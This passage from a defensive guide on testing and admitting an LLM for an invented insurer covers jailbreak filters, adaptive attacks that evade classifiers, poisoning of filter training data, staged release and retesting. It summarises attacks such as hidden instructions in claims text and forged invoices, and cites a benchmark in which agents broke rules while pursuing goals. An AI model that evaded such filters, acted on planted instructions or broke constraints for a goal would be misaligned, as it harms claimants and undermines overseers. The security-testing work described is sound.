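Slater tried filters written for one model on another. Those written for Mistral-7B-Instruct stopped the one harmful request that had got through on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Filters written for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini stopped one of the three that had got through on Mistral, and Gemma's filters stopped none of them. Mistral had the most filters, 223 against 62 for Gemma and 46 for Phi-3, which may be why its filters transferred best. The numbers are too small to estimate a transfer rate, and the models come from different families.

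The most effective kind of attack varied by model in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's experiments, so the team should also test attacks on each model. A reasonable rule is to try a prompt 20 times on each of three other members of the class that were altered in different ways, and add it to the class list if it succeeds at least once on two of them.

A prompt that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. A person has to confirm each success, because repeated tries give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a success. If the finding is critical, or the team can't obtain three other members, the team can add the prompt provisionally and confirm it later.

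In the invented example, the team tries the hidden sentence 20 times on each of three other models. It works 5 times on the publisher's 16-bit original, 9 times on a 4-bit copy of that original and never on a public version fine-tuned for customer service, so the team adds it to the class list. The long conversation that led to an unrelated lookup stays on the list for the insurer's own model. It worked in only 1 of 20 tries, and at that rate the team would need 59 tries on each model for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

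### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance, but a real attacker can search for a prompt that gets past the new filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence they meet. They used several automated methods and a competition with over 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

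Four of the defences were filters. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The search resembled TAP, except that it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score for each prompt. Many of the successful prompts looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

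These results show that the filters can fail, but not how often ordinary attackers would defeat them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large resources and, in attacks on the filters, access to their confidence score. A claimant at the insurer can't see the score or the summary and can submit only a few claims. An employee can try more often and see which prompts the filter blocks.

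A persistent attacker can get past a filter even when its score is hidden. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents an automated attack that relies only on whether the filter flagged each prompt. It succeeded against the input classifier for GPT-5 and against Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flags. They recommend monitoring many requests together, since no single request reveals the attack.

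The best reply to the objection is that those same Anthropic filters do not depend on a list of known attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the developers write rules about what is forbidden and what is allowed, generate training examples from the rules and add a large amount of harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version built after attackers found two ways around the first. Some scattered a harmful request through a longer text, and others made the model answer in coded language that looked harmless by itself.

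The new version therefore reads each answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal values, screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a separate classifier. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests.

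This is strong evidence that a filter can make attacks much harder, but it has limits. Anthropic tested its own product, and only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few legitimate users ask about those subjects in detail, whereas the insurer's legitimate and hostile prompts are all about claims. Finding only one weakness could also partly reflect chance. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the earlier version, and if the new system were no better, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the main test, with considerable effort and automated tools, found attacks on an intermediate version that worked across the dangerous questions.

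A prompt list therefore stops copied attacks and simple variations, but the insurer should expect a determined attacker to get past it. The team can measure how well the filter resists such an attacker by putting it in front of the sandboxed model and running the search program again, with the filter's decisions as feedback. In live use, the team should count flags for each employee and each claimant, because an adaptive attack usually triggers the filter many times before it succeeds.

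### What false alarms cost

In the invented example, the team trains a classifier on variants of its confirmed attacks. On prompts not used in training, it catches 95% of hostile ones and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. At the expected traffic, the results for one day would be as follows.

| | Hostile prompts | Legitimate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 50 | 49,950 |
| Blocked | About 47 | About 500 |
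| Let through | About 3 | About 49,450 |

Only about one blocked prompt in twelve is hostile, because legitimate prompts are much more common. Spending one minute on each blocked prompt would take a reviewer about nine hours a day.

The insurer expected about four successful attacks a day without a filter. If hostile prompts that pass the filter succeed at the same 8.2% rate, the insurer can now expect about one every five days. An adaptive attacker, however, would try to find prompts that pass the filter and succeed more often. The filter also has to check both claims and handlers' requests. If each check has its own 1% false-alarm rate, the filter will wrongly block almost 2% of requests that involve a claim.

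Published false-alarm rates differ so widely that choosing the filter matters more than choosing the threshold. At the insurer's volume, these rates would have the following effects.

| Filter and test | False-alarm rate | Legitimate prompts blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer classifiers, real traffic | 0.05% | 25 |
| Slater's automatic filters, harmless prompts | 2.3% | About 1,150 |
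| Llama Guard 4, harmless prompts in Slater's study | 43% | About 21,500 |

The comparison is rough because the texts differed, and the figure for Anthropic's system counts every flagged request, including any that were hostile. Filters that read answers have similar problems. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing guard models on five sets of safe answers and found false-alarm rates from 3.8% to 59.4%. It counted an alarm raised at any point while the answer was being written. Some of the sets were chosen to provoke false alarms, so ordinary claims summaries should cause fewer.

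The insurer's 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain too. If it comes from 10 false alarms in 1,000 legitimate prompts, the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 240 to 910 legitimate prompts blocked a day. Testing more legitimate prompts before the filter goes live takes little effort and narrows this range.

The insurer could also copy the two-stage design of Anthropic's system. The classifier would send the roughly 550 prompts it flags each day to a slower, more accurate judge, and the insurer would block only those that the judge also classifies as hostile. Most users would notice no delay, but any attack that the judge misclassifies as legitimate would get through.

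### Keeping the list secret

The prompt list contains working attacks, so it needs the same restrictions as the sandbox logs. The enforcement point can store exact-match entries as hashes. These do not reveal the prompts, but someone who already has a prompt can check whether it is listed. Regular expressions and embeddings reveal more, so the team should protect them as it does the prompts.

Keeping a defence secret slows attackers down, but the defence should not depend on it. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs a model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Their search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with full knowledge. The insurer should therefore test its filters against someone who knows how they work.

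Users should see the same short message whenever a request is blocked, without a score or rule name. Leaving out these details makes it harder for an honest user to rephrase the request, so the message should say whom to contact.

### Keeping the list free of poison

Someone who can add entries to the list can make the filter do harm. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked the method that Peng and colleagues introduced, which they say Anthropic has since adopted in its own safeguards. They submitted jailbreaks that contained a hidden instruction for the model that writes the variants. These prompts behaved like ordinary jailbreaks when a defender checked them, but they made the variant-writing model produce text of the attacker's choosing, which then entered the training data as examples of attacks.

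Poisoning 1% of the training data took only 18 submitted prompts. The researchers could make the filter block almost every harmless prompt in a chosen format or on a chosen subject. In one test, it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. It blocked an average of 77.8% across the targeted subjects and 4.7% across other subjects, so a defender who looked only at an overall rate could miss the damage. The researchers could also make the filter treat a chosen theme as a sign of safety, which let through up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the theme. At the insurer, an attacker might use the first method to block every claim that names a particular garage.

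Huang and colleagues tried two countermeasures. A language model that screened submitted prompts missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, which is trained to resist prompt injection, cut the false alarm rate on legal questions from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues used fixed attack text. In a different test, an adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against SecAlign 96% of the time.

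The insurer's current list comes from its own sandbox, so outsiders have had no chance to poison it. The risk begins when the team adds prompts from live traffic or another company. The team should then limit how many entries can come from one source and have a person read both the prompts and a sample of the variants. Before each new version of the filter goes live, the team should also test it on a fixed set of legitimate claims, with separate results for each type of claim, and keep the old version in case it has to switch back.

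### Updating and removing entries

A jailbreak detector loses accuracy as attackers invent new tricks. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

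These attackers did not adapt to the detector, so a filter under deliberate attack would probably lose accuracy faster. Piet and colleagues also found that retraining on the detector's own decisions works when attacks change gradually but fails against completely new ones. This retraining also adds live traffic to the training data with no human check, so an attacker could poison the data as Huang and colleagues did. With only 50 hostile prompts expected a day, the insurer can have a person confirm new attacks before retraining.

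Old entries also need review, because every pattern adds to the risk of false alarms. Slater suggests removing filters that no longer match any traffic and patterns that a broader one already covers. Removing unmatched filters is risky for rare, serious attacks, which a fraudster may use only a few times a year. The insurer therefore reviews its list every 90 days, when the records expire. It keeps the exact matches, which cause almost no false alarms. It removes any pattern that has blocked legitimate prompts but no confirmed attacks, unless the pattern belongs to a critical finding, in which case the team tries to narrow it.

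## Admitting the model to traffic and testing it again

To decide whether the insurer should use the model, somebody has to go beyond the test results and weigh the model's remaining failures against its usefulness. They can often reduce the harm by limiting what the model may do or who may use it.

### Possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The files are malicious, a backdoor is likely, or a severe failure has no workable remedy | A confirmed finding, and a record of the remedies considered |
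| Return for repair | The owner can change the cause, such as heavy compression or old software | The finding and the proposed change, then a new test |
| Admit to limited users or without tools | The remaining failures need a tool, or users the organisation can exclude | A test of the restricted configuration, and proof that the restriction works outside the model |
| Admit with guardrails | The remaining failures are tolerable at the rate the filter leaves | A second test with the guardrails on |
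| Admit fully | The model has no severe failures and an acceptable rate without a filter | Enough attempts for each harm, on the exact configuration |

An organisation can combine restrictions with guardrails. It should not treat a test that produced no data as a reason to admit a model. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The check labels a case "not evaluable" if no measurement exists for it.

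### Why one overall score is a poor threshold

A single limit, such as an attack success rate below 5%, would ignore how severe each successful attack is. The team could also lower the rate without improving the model. For example, adding 400 attack prompts from the library that never succeed, with five tries each, would cut the insurer's rate from 8.2% to 4.1%.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires a language model application to succeed at no less than 80% of test tasks and pass at least 95% of safety checks before release. The limits are separate, so high task success can't make up for poor safety. The paper describes the safety limit as near-zero tolerance for guardrail failures, but it is much looser than that for attacks. If 5% of the insurer's 50 hostile prompts a day succeeded, there would be five successful attacks every two days.

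*AGO AI Quality Gate* lets an administrator set each measurement to observe, review or block, but some severe failures block the release whatever the setting, including leaked personal data, leaked secrets and prompt injection. The insurer could likewise block admission after any confirmed disclosure of another claimant's data, or any hidden instruction that could change a payment. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security foundation, supports this approach, warning against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they seldom occur in tests.

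Because clean attempts never rule a failure out completely, the team has to decide how many are enough. Kaur derives the answer from the cost of each mistake. Let u be the probability that the model is unsafe, M the cost of admitting an unsafe model, and D the cost of delaying a safe one. Admission is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than that of delay:

u × M ≤ (1 − u) × D, or u / (1 − u) ≤ D / M

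If admitting an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100 before it is admitted. Suppose the odds start even and safe models fail half as often as unsafe ones. Reaching 1 to 100 then takes at least 915 independent attempts without a failure if unsafe models fail 1% of the time, 9,204 if they fail 0.1% of the time, and 92,097 if they fail 0.01% of the time.

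The insurer made only 600 attempts to cause disclosure, with 120 different prompts. Even if every attempt had failed, they would not have met the lowest of these figures. Where a failure is rare and very harmful, taking away the model's access to the data is usually more practical than testing until the remaining doubt is small enough.

### Who decides

Microsoft recommends that a security team review the test results and a business owner sign off before a model enters production. It also recommends that different people develop, review and deploy models. At the insurer, the testers would report the evidence, the claims manager would state what the model is worth to the department, and the head of security would decide whether to approve it. Someone else would then change the policy at the enforcement point, so that nobody could both approve a model and open it to traffic.

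The controller can safely refuse a model without human approval when a blocking rule applies, because a person can reverse the refusal. A person should have to approve admitting a model, because a leak is permanent.

An exception should come from a manager who outranks both the claims manager and the head of security and can accept the loss on the company's behalf. A privacy officer should also agree if the exception puts personal data at risk. The approval should state the failure in plain words. Otherwise the manager may approve an "8.2% attack success rate" without realising that the successful attacks include getting the model to pay false claims.

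### Estimating the risk behind a filter

Without a filter, the invented insurer expects about four successful attacks a day. A filter that stops 95% of hostile prompts lets through 2.5 a day, of which about 0.2 succeed, or about 75 a year. If attackers adapt so that the filter stops only half, 25 prompts get through each day and about two succeed.

Both estimates depend on the probes resembling real attacks. Real attackers may be less skilled than the search program, or may know more about claims. The number of hostile prompts could also change, since someone whose prompt is blocked may try ten more.

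The estimates also assume that the filter's misses are independent of the model's failures. An unusual wording might both get past the filter and cause the model to fail. If every prompt that the filter missed succeeded, the 95% filter would leave 2.5 successful attacks a day, about twelve times the estimate. If the filter missed only clumsy prompts that the model refuses anyway, none would succeed. Multiplying the separate rates can therefore give the wrong answer, so the team has to test the filter and model together.

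An average also obscures the worst attack. The hidden sentence that removes a fact from a summary worked in 60% of tries. A fraudster using similar sentences would succeed about 3% of the time against a filter that stops 95% of attempts, and 30% of the time against one that stops half.

### Removing or restricting the claims tool

The insurer could remove the tool and have handlers paste text into the chat themselves. It could also keep the tool but have it return only the claim the handler has open, possibly without its free-text field.

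| Measure | Hidden sentence (critical) | Forged invoice (medium) | Unrelated lookup (medium) | Effect on handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | Less often, until attackers adapt | Less often, until attackers adapt | Less often, until attackers adapt | About 500 legitimate prompts blocked a day |
| Remove the tool | Remains if handlers paste claimants' text | Remains | Impossible | Copying by hand |
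| Return only the open claim | Remains | Remains | Impossible | No comparison between claims |
| Return only the open claim, without free text | Impossible through the tool | Remains | Impossible | Handlers read the free text themselves |

Removing the tool does not stop the critical attack because the claimant's text can still reach the model. Leaving out the free text is more effective, provided claimants can't write instructions in another field. The team should therefore limit the remaining fields to dates, amounts and codes with a fixed format.

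The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, because a line in the standing instructions telling the model to open only one claim would not protect against an injected instruction to open another. The program behind the tool should take the claim number from the handler's session and ignore any other number the model requests. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing this by sending forged requests to the tool's access control without involving the model.

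Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* describes a recent incident in which such limits were missing. Attackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot on Instagram that they owned other people's accounts. The chatbot could change recovery email addresses and start password resets without a person's approval. Meta's breach notification reported 20,225 affected accounts. Accounts with two-factor authentication received reset requests but were not taken over. The incident supports having an independent check before a model's request takes effect. Versa sells network security products, but this precaution does not require them.

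### Testing again with the guardrails on

The second test covers the configuration that users would receive, including the filter, the restricted tool and the current serving software. The harness sends prompts through the same entry point that users would, because prompts sent straight to the model would bypass the filter. Before any attacks, the team checks that each control works in normal use. Otherwise, it could conclude that an attack defeated a filter that was never switched on.

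The test needs three sets of prompts:

- **Old attacks** show whether the known failures have stopped. The team should report separately any prompts that it used to train the filter, since a filter usually does well on those.
- **New adaptive attacks** come from a fresh search in which the program sees whether the filter blocked each prompt. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends variations such as synonyms, encodings and changes of format.
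- **Ordinary prompts** show how much legitimate work the filter blocks and whether the restrictions make the summaries worse. They should include subjects that resemble attacks, such as a handler's questions about suspected fraud.

A model can still pass the test after a successful attack if the organisation detects the attack in time. OWASP AI Exchange allows testers to consider how far an alert and a quick response would limit the damage. For example, an alert could catch a forged invoice before anyone uses it, but it would be too late if a fraudster had already read bank details.

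In the invented example, the head of security returns the model for repair on the fifth day and extends the hold by ten working days. The team restricts the tool to the open claim, excluding the claim's free text, adds the filter and repeats the test.

| Set | Blocked | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 old chat prompts and conversations, five tries each | 285 by the filter | 6 of 1,500 tries (0.4%) |
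| 60 new adaptive prompts, five tries each | 30 by the filter | 12 of 300 tries (4%) |
| 100 old records with hidden instructions | The tool returns none of the planted text | 0 |
| 200 forged requests for other claims | All by the tool's access control | 0 |
| 2,000 ordinary requests | 20 by the filter | Not applicable |

At 50 hostile prompts a day, these rates give about 0.2 successes a day if the attacks are old and two if they are adaptive. These results match the earlier estimates because the figures are invented, and a real test could give very different ones. Two people read every answer to the attacks that passed the filter. All 18 successes are unwanted documents of low consequence, such as forged invoices, and none reveals another claim or changes a summary. The head of security therefore admits the model with guardrails and the restricted tool, and 20 handlers use it at first.

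### Staged release and rollback

A staged release opens the model to a small group, then to larger groups if the results stay within limits set in advance. The insurer plans three stages and uses the 4% adaptive success rate for each.

| Stage | Prompts a day | Hostile prompts expected | Successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 handlers for two weeks | 500 | 0.5 | One in 50 days |
| One regional office for four weeks | 5,000 | 5 | One in 5 days |
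| All handlers | 50,000 | 50 | Two a day |

The first stage is good for finding false alarms and faults. In ten working days it produces about 5,000 ordinary prompts, and a 1% false-alarm rate would block about 50 of them. It provides almost no evidence about attacks, because if five hostile prompts each had a 4% chance of succeeding, the chance that any would succeed would be less than one in five. Two weeks without an incident therefore does not justify skipping the second test or removing the filter.

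The insurer moves to the next stage only if the filter blocks fewer than 2% of ordinary prompts and the team can explain every lookup the tool rejected. One confirmed disclosure of another claimant's data at any stage triggers a rollback.

A rollback restores the last configuration that passed. The team should save the weights, template, standing instructions, tool permissions, software version and filter version together, because an old model with a new filter is an untested combination. But restoring everything can bring back an old flaw. For example, restoring the employee's original version of Ollama would bring back the bug that leaked the server's memory. The insurer has no earlier approved model, so its first rollback would put the model back on hold, and the handlers would read the files themselves.

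### How resistance changes between versions

A provider can change a hosted model without any action by the customer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used two attacks to compare three of Anthropic's hosted models on 7,826 harmful requests. One was the TAP search, and the other, PAP, reworded each request once with a persuasive framing, such as an appeal to authority. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

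| Model | TAP | One persuasive rewording | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Resistance improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and fell again with Fable 5.1, though TAP's success on requests that endanger children dropped from 10.17% with Fable 5 to 5.49% with Fable 5.1. The combined 8.19% was measured and is unrelated to the insurer's invented 8.2%.

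Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the increase, so he claims only its direction, not its size. One of his arguments for that direction is weak. He says that the gap under TAP disappears when he counts only the prompts that the models answered, but his figures for those prompts are 9.7% and 12.1%. The gap under persuasion remains large when counted the same way, at 0.7% and 9.5%. The tests also left out the system prompts and filters that a deployed product might add.

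Other comparisons show changes in both directions. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 19.0% for Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The study ran its search for attacks only three times on each of these open-weight models, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact rates. Harmful attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4–7.9% of the time. A team that tests a new version with only its old prompts could therefore mistake a change of weaknesses for an improvement.

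*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether agents break rules while pursuing a goal, which is a different failure from a jailbreak. The violation rate was lower in the newer model in five of nine product families and higher in the other four. Several of these changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the paper treats the increases for the Grok and GPT models as real.

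An organisation that uses a hosted model should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, because a name that always refers to the latest version can suddenly switch to an untested model. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the organisation should test the replacement before its current version is retired.

### What triggers a retest

The controller records a hash or version number for every part of the approved configuration and regularly compares these values with those of the running system. Some changes don't alter these values, so the controller also needs other signals.

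| Trigger | How the controller detects it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The file hash no longer matches | The whole test |
| Changed system prompt or template | The hash of the instructions changes, in the stored file or in decrypted requests | The whole test |
| New tool or wider permissions | Tool descriptions in requests change, or the access system logs a new permission | The whole test, starting with direct requests to the tool |
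| New documents | The document store reports a new source or a new group of people who can edit it | Hidden instructions |
| New serving software | The server reports a different version | Ordinary prompts, the library and file checks |
| New provider version | The version name changes, the provider sends a notice, or answers to fixed prompts shift | The whole test |
| New attack family | Another team or a published source reports it, and a person enters it | That attack on every model it could affect |
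| Live incident | A user reports it, a planted marker appears in an answer, or the tool refuses unusual requests | The attack, its variants and any repair |

An insurer adds documents every day, so retesting the model for each one would be impractical. A new source of text is a stronger reason to retest, especially if outsiders can write to it. An urgent security update should not wait for a full retest, since the delay would leave a known flaw unfixed. The team can install the update, run the short checks and limit the model's use until the checks finish.

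Fixed prompts can reveal a provider's unannounced change, but a small set detects only large changes. A tester would need about 270 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2.72% to 8.19% at the 5% significance level. Twenty prompts a day could show a change in the style of the answers, which would be a reason to run the larger test.

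The controller also needs to retest models on a schedule, because it cannot detect some changes. Microsoft recommends red-teaming monthly or quarterly, running automated tests at each model update, and testing again after repairs. The insurer's vulnerability records expire after 90 days, so a quarterly test fits that period.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its strictest requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Those systems must resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A tool that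 only summarises claims may fall outside them, but the insurer needs legal advice on this. Data-protection law can apply to the claims records either way.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223, a security standard for AI systems, in December 2025. Organisations have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. The standard requires an organisation that operates an AI system to test it before deployment, rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use, and give the system only the permissions it needs. It recommends being able to restore a known good state, using independent testers, and treating a major update as a new version.

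The standard distinguishes developers from operators and counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer. The insurer is both, because its employee fine-tuned the model. ETSI also notes that an operator who changes a system can become a provider under the EU AI Act, and providers have more duties than users.

Microsoft's cloud security benchmark labels model approval, limited tool permissions and continuous red-teaming "must have", but this is advice to customers and is not legally binding. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is also voluntary, recommends that organisations decide whether to proceed with deployment, evaluate the system's security, and assign responsibility for switching it off if it behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

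The OWASP foundation publishes free guidance with no legal force. Its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs. Unbounded consumption, the insurer's runaway cost, is sixth. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says this edition is the first to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of real incidents. The list is useful for checking a test plan for obvious gaps, but it sets no success rate at which a model may be admitted. OWASP still classes its separate *AI Testing Guide* as an incubator project.
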